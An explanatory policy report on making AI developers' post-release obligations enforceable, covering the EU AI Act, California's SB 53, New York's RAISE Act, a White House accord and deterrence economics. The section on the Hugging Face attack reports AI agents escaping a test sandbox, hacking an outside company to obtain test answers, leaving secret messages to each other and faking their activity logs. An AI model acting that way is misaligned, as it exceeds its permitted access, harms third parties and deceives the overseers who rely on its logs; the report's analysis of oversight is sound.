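# Making post-deployment obligations on AI developers enforceable over the long term

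## What is a post-deployment obligation, and what makes one enforceable?

A post-deployment obligation is a duty that binds the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model or system after its release. A statute, a regulator's order, a contract or a company's public promise can create one. *Post-Deployment Regulatory Oversight for General-Purpose Large Language Models*, an early argument for such duties, proposed that the United States supplement its sector-by-sector oversight with oversight of general-purpose models in use, perhaps through a new agency. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on the most powerful models that cover incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). It is harder to ensure that such a duty still binds years later, when people may be paying less attention and the model, its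 owner or the government may have changed.

The case for post-deployment obligations rests on how little testing before release can reveal. Stein and Dunlop (2024) point out in *Safe beyond sale* that a model may perform differently once someone connects it to a web browser or uses it in a way its developer never considered. No one can fully anticipate how two AI systems will interact, either.

### Reporting, usage limits and audits

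A reporting duty requires a developer to give information to an authority. For example, the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, requires developers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European AI Office. General-purpose models can perform many kinds of task, and "with systemic risk" is the Act's category for the most capable ones. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found only three binding incident-reporting duties on developers in its sample, all from EU law. The sample excludes the United States and China.

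A usage limit restricts who may use a model, or for what, and obliges the developer to keep that restriction working. In 2026 the White House invoked export controls to bar foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from using Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, two Anthropic models. Anthropic found the limit so complex to apply that it shut the models down, according to a critical commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

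An audit duty requires the developer to let somebody else examine its model or records. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act give the AI Office powers of this sort over models already on the market.

Post-deployment obligations differ from both pre-release testing and liability. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) uses the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a firm must test its product before release, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. Under liability, a court awards damages after somebody has suffered harm and proved who caused it, so a careless developer may owe nothing for years. A developer can breach a post-deployment obligation without hurting anyone, for example by missing a report.

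Regulators often combine these tools. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, approves drugs, then inspects factories and orders further trials. For AI, liability looks like a poor substitute for continuing duties, at least in Europe. In February 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have adapted civil procedure to problems of proof with AI. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reports no successor.

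### The six parts of an enforceable obligation

Schwab and colleagues argue that a duty to report serious incidents cannot be enforced in practice unless it has four elements: a body that receives the report, an event that triggers it, a deadline, and a consequence for failing to report. Usage limits and audits need more general versions of much the same elements. A duty that has to last also needs legal authority that continues after release, clarity about whom it binds, and evidence, all of which the four elements presuppose. An enforceable obligation therefore has a legal basis, a named party, a measurable duty, a source of evidence, someone who looks at the evidence, and a consequence for noncompliance.

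American drug law shows what happens when a regulator has no *legal basis* for enforcing obligations after release. According to a drug guide from Skyscape, before 2007 the FDA could demand commitments from a manufacturer only while a drug awaited approval, and it could not enforce them afterwards. Congress had to pass a statute to change that. Much AI policy still lacks such a legal basis. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order, sets up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to advanced models, and it states that it creates no right enforceable in court. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) observes that voluntary guidance can be more detailed than a binding law and still carry no penalty for a company that ignores it.

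The *named party* matters because several companies are usually involved in supplying a model to its users. One firm trains the model, another may host it, and a third builds an application with it. Among the evaluation and verification rules that Schwab and colleagues catalogued, 43 fall on a deployer (an organisation that puts an AI system to use) and 40 on a provider, the usual legal word for the developer. A regulator that pursues the wrong firm learns little, because deployers often lack the developer's technical information.

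A duty is *measurable* when an outsider can tell whether the developer met it. Safety testing is the test that rules in the twenty-jurisdiction sample name most often, but the great majority of those rules don't define what counts as failing. Only 6 of 27 reporting provisions state a deadline in hours or days. Vague duties can still be enforced. Courts apply standards such as "undue delay" and "reasonable care" all the time, and a developer that waited six months to report a serious incident would struggle to defend itself. Schwab and colleagues therefore go a little far when they conclude that a duty with no stated deadline has no point at which anyone can breach it. But vagueness does make enforcement harder, because somebody has to argue that the developer fell short, and a regulator with newer problems will be less willing to do that.

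*Evidence* is needed for verification, which means using material that the developer does not fully control to find out whether it is meeting an obligation. Self-assessment appears in 90 of the 136 evaluation provisions in the same sample, and an independent third party in only 30. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one the company had tested. The study used only public documents and ordinary customer access, so a regulator with power to demand internal records could presumably see more.

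Evidence helps enforce an obligation only if someone with the authority to respond reviews it. Fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions in the sample require anyone to send the result to a named authority. Of the eleven jurisdictions with a body that can test models, only the EU has one that can also act on its findings.

The last element is the *consequence* of noncompliance, which 19 of the 27 reporting provisions do not specify. Even a specified fine may not be enough. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that large technology firms often treat regulatory fines as a budgeted expense.

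A weak condition might read, in full, "monitor the model for misuse". A strong one might require the developer to submit a report every 31 January that lists the accounts it closed for misuse, by type; every serious incident, with its date; and every change to the model or its safety filters.

| Part | "Monitor the model for misuse" | The annual report |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | None, if the sentence appears only in the developer's safety framework (its published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks) | A statute that lets the regulator demand the report after release |
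| Named party | Unclear: developer, host and application maker can each point to another | The developer, and any company that later takes over the model |
| Measurable duty | Hardly any: one employee who reads complaints once a month is monitoring | The report arrived on time with every listed item, or it did not |
| Source of evidence | Whatever logs the developer chose to keep | The report, plus the underlying logs, which the developer must keep for five years |
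| Someone who looks | Nobody in particular | A named office that must answer each report in writing within 90 days |
| Consequence | None that could easily attach, since a breach is so hard to show | A fine for each day the report is late or incomplete |

Much of the right-hand column does not follow from requiring a dated report. A drafter who wrote only "file a report every January" would create a measurable duty but little else, and would need to add separate provisions for the five-year logs, the office that must reply and the daily fine.

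The strong condition also has a weakness, because it only measures whether a developer files its reports. A developer could look for misuse half-heartedly, close a handful of accounts, report them on time and comply in full. The report's fixed contents could also become outdated. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, so categories that a regulator sets in 2026 could miss the most important kinds of misuse in 2031. The vague condition at least covers misuse that nobody foresaw. It probably makes sense to keep both, with the broad duty stating the aim and the report giving a regulator something to check.

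### Who controls a model after release

Whether a developer can carry out a duty depends on how it released the model. When a company serves a model over the internet, users send requests and the company keeps the model, so it can retrain the model, change the filters around it or withdraw it. Anthropic, for example, took Claude Fable offline for weeks and brought it back with new guardrails that limit its capabilities.

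Open weights are model parameters that a developer publishes for anyone to download, run and modify. Once other people have copies, the developer cannot shut them off. It can still report what it learns about the model, but it can hardly guarantee how others will use it. Obligations to limit use therefore depend on the developer hosting the model far more than obligations to report do. Abraham and Bucknall say their disclosure proposal applies most directly to hosted models, because people who download open weights may alter them substantially.

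### Two older regimes

AI rules are too new to show how conditions hold up over decades, so the evidence has to come from other fields. A Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) is a safety program that the FDA can require for a drug with a serious risk. The company that holds the drug's approval must run the program and send the FDA periodic assessments of whether it works. The FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* gives the example of Zyprexa Relprevv, an injectable antipsychotic that carries a small risk of delirium or coma. Only certified facilities that can observe patients for at least three hours may administer it.

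In aviation, a special condition is a safety standard that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes for a particular aircraft design when existing rules don't cover a novel feature (FAA, *What is a special condition?*, 2011). For example, the FAA proposed special conditions for a Cessna 525 with new winglets and an active system for reducing loads. Special conditions are meant to provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the ordinary rules (FAA, *Special conditions*).

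Both regimes attach conditions to a product that a regulator approves under uncertainty. According to the FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about REMS*, without a REMS these drugs would not get approval or would leave the market. REMS date from the 2007 statute, and the FAA's rule on special conditions was already being amended in 1967.

### Compliance decay and formal release

An obligation can properly end through formal release, which is a recorded decision by the competent authority that the obligation is no longer needed. For example, the FDA can release a REMS, or remove parts of one, after it reviews the sponsor's assessments or other information and finds the extra measures unnecessary.

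Compliance decay is a gradual decline in how fully a developer meets an obligation, or how fully anyone checks it, without a formal decision to lift it. Reports arrive later, then contain less, and eventually nobody asks for them. Decay can look like a release from the outside because there is less activity in both cases, but a release leaves a dated decision that other people can read and contest, while decay may leave no trace except missing paperwork.

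Decay can be hard to distinguish from other kinds of failure. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later sponsors had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies and had submitted another 8 for review. That is a poor result, but it doesn't prove decay, because a single count cannot show a fall and some of the further studies may not yet have been due.

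Postponing an obligation fits neither definition. In July 2026, an EU regulation amending the AI Act postponed its duties for one large group of high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Lawmakers made this decision openly, but they did not find the duties unnecessary.

### Limits of the comparison

Drug makers and aircraft manufacturers need permission to sell their products, but most AI developers do not. The AI Now Institute considers this requirement a strong reason why drug companies obey the law. The pressure continues after approval. Carpenter and Ezell note that a drug company's profits depend on a stream of future products, so even a rich firm wants to stay on good terms with the regulator. If drug companies neglect their duties under a regulator that can hold up their next drug, AI developers will probably do no better under a weaker one. Where drug companies did comply,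 the regulator's power to withhold approval may have mattered more than the conditions it imposed, so their compliance is weaker evidence of how AI developers would behave.

The contrast between China and the United States is less clear than it was. China requires a filing for generative AI services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and providers had completed 796 filings by the end of February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026). In the United States, the June 2026 executive order expressly declines to authorise mandatory licensing. Yet by October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) described a licensing system in practice, under a framework that the administration had not published. An unpublished framework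 may give the government plenty of leverage, but outsiders can't judge whether a developer has met its duties if those duties aren't stated.

AI models also change faster than drugs or aircraft. A drug's molecule stays the same, so the experience of thousands of patients provides evidence about the same drug, and an aircraft design changes slowly. The Chinese developer DeepSeek continuously used the name deepseek-chat for a model that went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Rules often require new disclosure or testing after a "material" change, but Abraham and Bucknall found that they rarely define the term. Regulators also know less about what to look for in AI models. Doctors have studied drug-induced liver damage for decades, but there is no settled list of what a general-purpose model might do wrong.

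AI may be easier to supervise than drugs in one respect, because a company that hosts a model can record each request, while a drug's sponsor does not see each dose. Stein and Dunlop report that some companies already scan conversations to find and close the accounts of state-backed hackers. How much of this information a government should see is a separate dispute, and Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of people's chats would limit political freedom.

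## Which obligations follow an AI release in 2026, and how have they been enforced so far?

At the end of 2026, most obligations on developers of highly capable AI models in the European Union and the United States come from the EU AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and a voluntary accord that six companies signed with the White House in September. An Illinois statute covers largely the same matters as the other two state laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute.

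| Rules | Who must comply | Main duties after release | Duration | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic risk | Keep documentation current; for systemic-risk models, also manage risks and report serious incidents | No end date | European Commission, through its AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
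| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Monitor performance; report serious incidents within 15 days or less | The system's lifetime | National authorities | The same |
| SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Follow and update a published safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | No end date | California Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
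| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same developers | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | No end date | New York Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | Six signatories | Form a safety team, hire an auditor, adopt internal standards | Dates for starting only | None | None |

These obligations have no end date, but a developer can still stop being subject to them. The EU Act comes close to a formal process for this, since a provider whose model the Commission has designated as posing systemic risk can, after six months, ask it to reconsider. SB 53 has no equivalent, but its heaviest duties apply only to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company whose revenue fell below that threshold would drop out of them automatically, even if nobody had decided that its models had become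 safer.

### The EU AI Act

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. Providers must also explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build it into their products, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from keeping the technical documentation and from informing those companies, unless the model poses systemic risk.

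Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and must assess and reduce the risks the model could pose across the EU. It must also protect the model against cyberattack, track serious incidents, and report them "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily sign to help show compliance, sets deadlines for these reports of between two and fifteen days, depending on the harm.

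The ongoing duties have no fixed term, but the Act sets one for record-keeping. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, who must keep the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission's enforcement powers range from mild to severe. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if that information is not enough to determine whether the provider is complying or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. The evaluation can include access to source code. Article 93 lets the Commission request that the provider comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

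Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider for breaching its main duties, and also for ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model. This helps enforce long-term obligations, because if the Commission suspects that a developer has stopped complying, it can fine the developer for an incomplete reply without having to prove that its model is dangerous.

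Articles 72 and 73 apply to high-risk systems, meaning AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices. A developer of general-purpose AI has these duties only if it also provides a high-risk system. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. Article 73 requires it to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. The provider has at most fifteen days from learning of an incident to report it, ten if somebody died, and two if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

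For high-risk systems, the Act's fines apply to these duties indirectly. Its list of finable breaches omits Articles 72 and 73 but includes a provider's duty to run a quality management system, which must cover monitoring after sale and a procedure for reporting incidents. It may be some time before anyone tests this, because the July 2026 postponement means many providers do not yet owe the Act's most precise reporting duties.

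### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Regulatory Oversight (2025), a legal blog. O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) recounts that Newsom had vetoed a different safety bill, SB 1047, the year before. SB 53 does not require the annual third-party audits or the kill switch that, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, SB 1047 would have required.

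The statute applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as large frontier developers. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. It must also publish a report with each new or substantially modified model and, normally every three months, send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

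All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But only large developers face the civil penalty, and only the Attorney General can seek it.

SB 53's most unusual feature is that a large developer can be fined for failing to follow its own published safety framework, even though the state had no part in writing it. How much this achieves depends on what the company chose to promise and how easily it can promise less the following year.

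Lawmakers weakened the bill before they passed it. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and took assessments of internal use out of public view. The amendments also narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that result in actual harm.

The EU can impose much larger penalties than California. For a developer with worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the EU's maximum is €600 million. California would have to prove several hundred separate violations, each penalized at the maximum, to reach a similar sum. Even for the smallest company that SB 53 classes as large, a single penalty is at most 0.2% of revenue.

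New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no enforcement record. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amended text follows SB 53 closely, but it requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write detailed rules. The penalty rises to $3 million for later violations. An increase is sensible in a law that has to work for years, because it discourages companies from treating the first fine as a fee they can keep paying, though $3 million is still very little for a large AI developer.

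### The White House accord

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and the September 2026 accord signed by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic does not create one. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the original text listed four commitments without dates, and that the companies agreed to dates in December after meeting the administration's AI task force.

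By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, announce a roadmap for technical safety controls and form an internal team to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Unlike many AI statutes, these promises have named parties and clear dates. An outsider can find out in January whether Nvidia has hired an auditor. After that, the commitments become much harder to check. Stan notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could sign a contract on 30 December, receive no findings for two years and still comply. A company whose board committee never met could say that it had aimed to hold a meeting. Because the accord is voluntary, a signatory that missed every date would not be fined,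 though it would face embarrassment and perhaps a worse relationship with the White House.

### Europe's first requests for information

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It used them on 24 August to send providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

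Mätzler is a lawyer who represents such providers, so has some interest in making the requests sound demanding, but also saw the change firsthand. Before August, supervision was "very cooperative". In Mätzler's reading, the requests show that the Office now expects providers to have worked out which rules apply to them and drafted their documentation. It also expects them either to have signed the Code of Practice or to be able to show compliance another way.

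A request for information is the mildest of the Office's formal powers. It can establish that a document exists and what it contains, but to learn whether the document describes the model accurately, the Office would probably need to evaluate the model, which Article 92 allows. The Office's speed is also weak evidence that it will keep enforcing the rules. A new regulator has every reason to send letters in its first month. Enforcement will be harder to sustain once the same companies have answered the same questions several times and the staff who wrote the questions have left.

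The channels the Office opened may matter more in the long run. Mätzler lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on somebody else's model. Each can bring in evidence that the developer does not control and can prompt an inquiry in a year when the Office had not planned one.

### How the Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53

California's law faced a serious test much sooner. In July 2026, AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, broke out of an internal test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the incident.

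OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Its researchers had switched off the filters that block such activity in the public product and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the test answers. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that they were its own.

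Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for OpenAI to report it under SB 53.

California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

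Arnold and Llerena applied this category to the attack in July and found it unclear whether the attack qualified. OpenAI designed its test to draw out hacking skill but did not intend it to produce an attack on a real company, so the exception for evaluations arguably did not apply. Public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, so it was uncertain whether they had deceived anyone. An increase in catastrophic risk looked hardest to show, because the attack caused no physical injury and only limited financial loss.

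In late August, after Snow testified, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published an investigation. According to Mission Local, it found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. That makes deception much easier to argue than it was at the hearing, though the state could still be right, since the link to a future catastrophe remains debatable. This order of events supports one of Arnold and Llerena's main objections, which is that incident reports are supposed to produce information, but these laws make the duty to report depend on information that only an investigation can supply.

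A spokesperson for the emergency office defended the law by saying it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That aim is reasonable, because an office that received a notice for every stolen password would soon stop reading them. But it does not explain well why the law should leave out an attack in which a developer lost control of hundreds of agents and an outside company suffered the damage. Arnold and Llerena point out that even if SB 53 had applied, the mandatory report would have contained little more than a date and a brief summary.

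OpenAI's publicly known disputes over SB 53 concern its safety promises. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused the company of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it believed it was in compliance. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation (Fortune, 2026). In September, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control, for its latest models (Forlini, 2026: *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

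These allegations fit the statute far better than the July attack does, because they concern a large developer's own published commitments, which outsiders can compare with what the company released. A watchdog can allege a violation, but only the Attorney General can seek a penalty. When that office stays silent, the public cannot tell whether it examined the complaint and found nothing or never looked. Legislators seem to be in much the same position. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

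### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the attack in September 2026. His office had served OpenAI with a subpoena by the end of that month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It describes an attack that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state alleges that in the preceding weeks, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by assuring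 it that such tests were run under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies.

The complaint's caption cites two older laws and not SB 53. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code allows public bodies to stop a public nuisance. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because breaking another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The claim that OpenAI broke its own policies also resembles a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a published framework. But the opening pages, which set out the core of the state's case, rely on allegations of unsafe testing and misleading assurances and do not mention SB 53.

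A state lawyer would have good reasons to choose the older laws. California's emergency office had already testified that the attack was not reportable, which would have weakened a case about a missing report. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state does not have to prove a death or a billion dollars in damage, and a court can order a company to change how it operates. The maximum penalty is only $2,500 per violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53. However, courts have some discretion in how they count violations, so penalties for a misleading statement to millions of users could add up to a large sum.

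Much of the dispute is about information. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That admission is important, but the state says it got little else. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's description of what the subpoenas produced, which was a little material that was already public, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen partly redacted messages to outsiders. If that description is accurate, the European approach has an advantage, since the Commission can fine a provider for an incomplete answer without first winning a case about the underlying conduct.

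OpenAI rejects California's account of its attitude. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address misaligned model activity", and that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). In August, OpenAI had already announced more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of its models' written reasoning (*‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, 2026).

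The complaint that OpenAI was singled out has some merit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI. The law is SB 53, which OpenAI now wants strengthened. But other companies' accidents do not rebut the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions. That charge may be the easier one to litigate, since a court can compare what the company wrote with what it did. The state's allegations remain unproven.

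Four days before California sued, a group of nonprofits brought a wider case under the same unfair-competition statute. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and argues that they have no realistic plan to prevent their systems from causing harm. The nonprofits could not have sued for penalties under SB 53, because only the Attorney General can seek them. Unlike Attorney General Bonta, private parties suing under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they lost money or property as a result of the practice they are challenging.

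### Duties that begin at release

California's suit, the most prominent enforcement action against an AI developer so far, does not concern a post-deployment obligation. All of the 80-odd losses of control that OpenAI admitted took place in testing. The public broadcaster KQED reported that OpenAI attributed the July attack to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. None of the agents involved was working for a customer. A duty that starts only when a developer releases a model might not cover such an event.

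The EU Act is the most exposed to this problem. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Signatories of the Code of Practice agree to assess risks during and after development, which partly offsets the exclusion. It is much less clear what the AI Office could do about an accident involving a model that its developer never sells. The Office could not have fined anyone in July in any case, because its powers had not yet begun.

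SB 53's duty to report incidents, by contrast, covers frontier models whether or not the developer has released them, and its quarterly summaries deal specifically with internal use. The law failed in July because the attack did too little of the kinds of damage that the law counts. An earlier trigger would help with a law like the EU's, which starts too late, but closing the gap in SB 53 would take a broader definition of an incident.

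Arnold and Llerena want transparency laws to pay much more attention to models that the public cannot use. They argue that developers are likely to be the first and most sophisticated users of their own models, and may run them with fewer safeguards than customers get. Covering these models could be costly. It could also discourage companies from looking for risks, because if a risk assessment triggers a duty to report and has no minimum standard, a company does best by assessing as little as it can. Arnold and Llerena propose setting minimum requirements and letting companies send periodic reports that combine and anonymise minor incidents.

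Duties after release are still needed. The Straits Times reports that British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting in the province, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT. The case concerns what the developer of a public product should do with information it gathers while people use it.

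## Why does compliance weaken over time?

A developer may meet an obligation carefully in its first year and neglect it by its sixth, even though the rule has not changed. This is partly because the expected penalty for a breach falls if the regulator becomes less likely to catch it.

### The deterrence model

In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), the economist Gary Becker treated breaking the law as an ordinary choice, which people make when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (Becker, 1992), he traced the idea to a day in the 1960s when he was late to examine a student at Columbia University. He compared the price of a car park with the likely cost of a ticket, parked illegally on the street, and did not get a ticket.

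In the model, a company that cares only about money and is indifferent to risk complies if *p* × *f* is greater than *s*, where *p* is the chance that the regulator detects and punishes a breach, *f* is the penalty, and *s* is what the company saves by not complying.

Suppose a developer would save $2 million a year by ignoring a duty to monitor its model, and the penalty for doing so is $10 million. The regulator has a 50% chance of detecting the breach in the year of release, and that chance falls by a fifth each year afterward.

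| Years after release | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Saving from not complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $5.00 million | $2 million |
| 1 | 40% | $4.00 million | $2 million |
| 2 | 32% | $3.20 million | $2 million |
| 3 | 25.6% | $2.56 million | $2 million |
| 4 | 20.5% | $2.05 million | $2 million |
| 5 | 16.4% | $1.64 million | $2 million |

In year four, the expected penalty is still slightly higher than the saving. In year five it is lower, so compliance stops paying.

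Doubling the fine to $20 million delays this by only about three years, and keeping compliance in the developer's financial interest through year ten would take a fine of more than $37 million. The regulator could get the same result with the original fine by keeping the chance of detection above 20%, well below its starting level.

Governments may still prefer the bigger fine, because catching offenders costs money and raising a penalty costs very little. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy combines a tiny chance of punishment with an enormous penalty. But he noted that judges and juries may then refuse to convict, and that studies of seven serious crimes suggested offenders usually respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the sentence. Those studies covered crimes such as robbery and car theft, so they are only loosely relevant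 to companies.

### What the model leaves out

Becker used a single variable for every other influence on an offender, including willingness to break the law. For a company, that variable has to cover its reputation, the professional norms of its staff, and its managers' fear of personal punishment.

These influences seem to matter a good deal. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills. Over nine years, the mills violated their limits on two common water pollutants 423 times, and regulators imposed 24 fines averaging $48,000, or about $2,700 per violation. Yet in an average month, only about 2% of the mills were in violation. Fines this small and rare probably can't explain such high compliance by themselves, although some mills may have feared a much larger one. Shimshack and Ward also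 note that employees who deliberately misreport pollution can go to jail, which gives them a personal reason to be honest.

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) draws on Braithwaite's interviews with executives and his observation of inspections in several industries. Executives whose companies had been through public scandals cared deeply about their reputations, even though few of the scandals had seriously damaged profits. Nursing homes often agreed to expensive improvements in places where the regulator never took anyone to court. When Braithwaite asked why, some managers answered, "because it is the law". People tend to describe their own motives generously, but the homes did pay for the improvements.

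Companies also differ in how readily they comply. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, based on his experience with American price controls during the Second World War. He thought 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the remaining 75% would probably obey as long as the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible. This was an official's impression, not a measurement. If it is roughly right, most of the harm from weak enforcement comes from ordinary firms that would otherwise have complied.

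### How obligations lose their force

*Regulators turn to new problems.* They have limited staff, so older problems get less attention. Shimshack and Ward report that safety inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator, fell by more than half between their mid-1980s peak and 2000. Criminal tax prosecutions also fell by more than half between 1992 and 2002. Companies notice such changes. In Shimshack and Ward's account, a mill judges its risk mainly from what the regulator has done recently, so each violation the regulator ignores lowers the penalty the mill expects next time.

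Attention can also return. Ayres and Braithwaite report that enforcement of the US Clean Water Act fell to 27% of its 1977 level by 1982, but after a public backlash it was 30% above that level in 1984. A company that stopped complying in 1981 would have saved money for a few years and then faced a much tougher regulator.

*Reports become routine and their data get worse.* An official who receives much the same report every year has less and less reason to read it closely, and a company that suspects nobody reads its reports has little reason to get the numbers right. Regulators who rely too heavily on reports can also encourage companies to distort them. *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries* (Gray and Mendeloff, 2002) describes an early-1980s policy under which OSHA inspectors began routine visits by checking a plant's injury records. If the plant's injury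 rate was below the manufacturing average, they left without inspecting the workplace, so a plant could avoid an inspection by recording fewer injuries.

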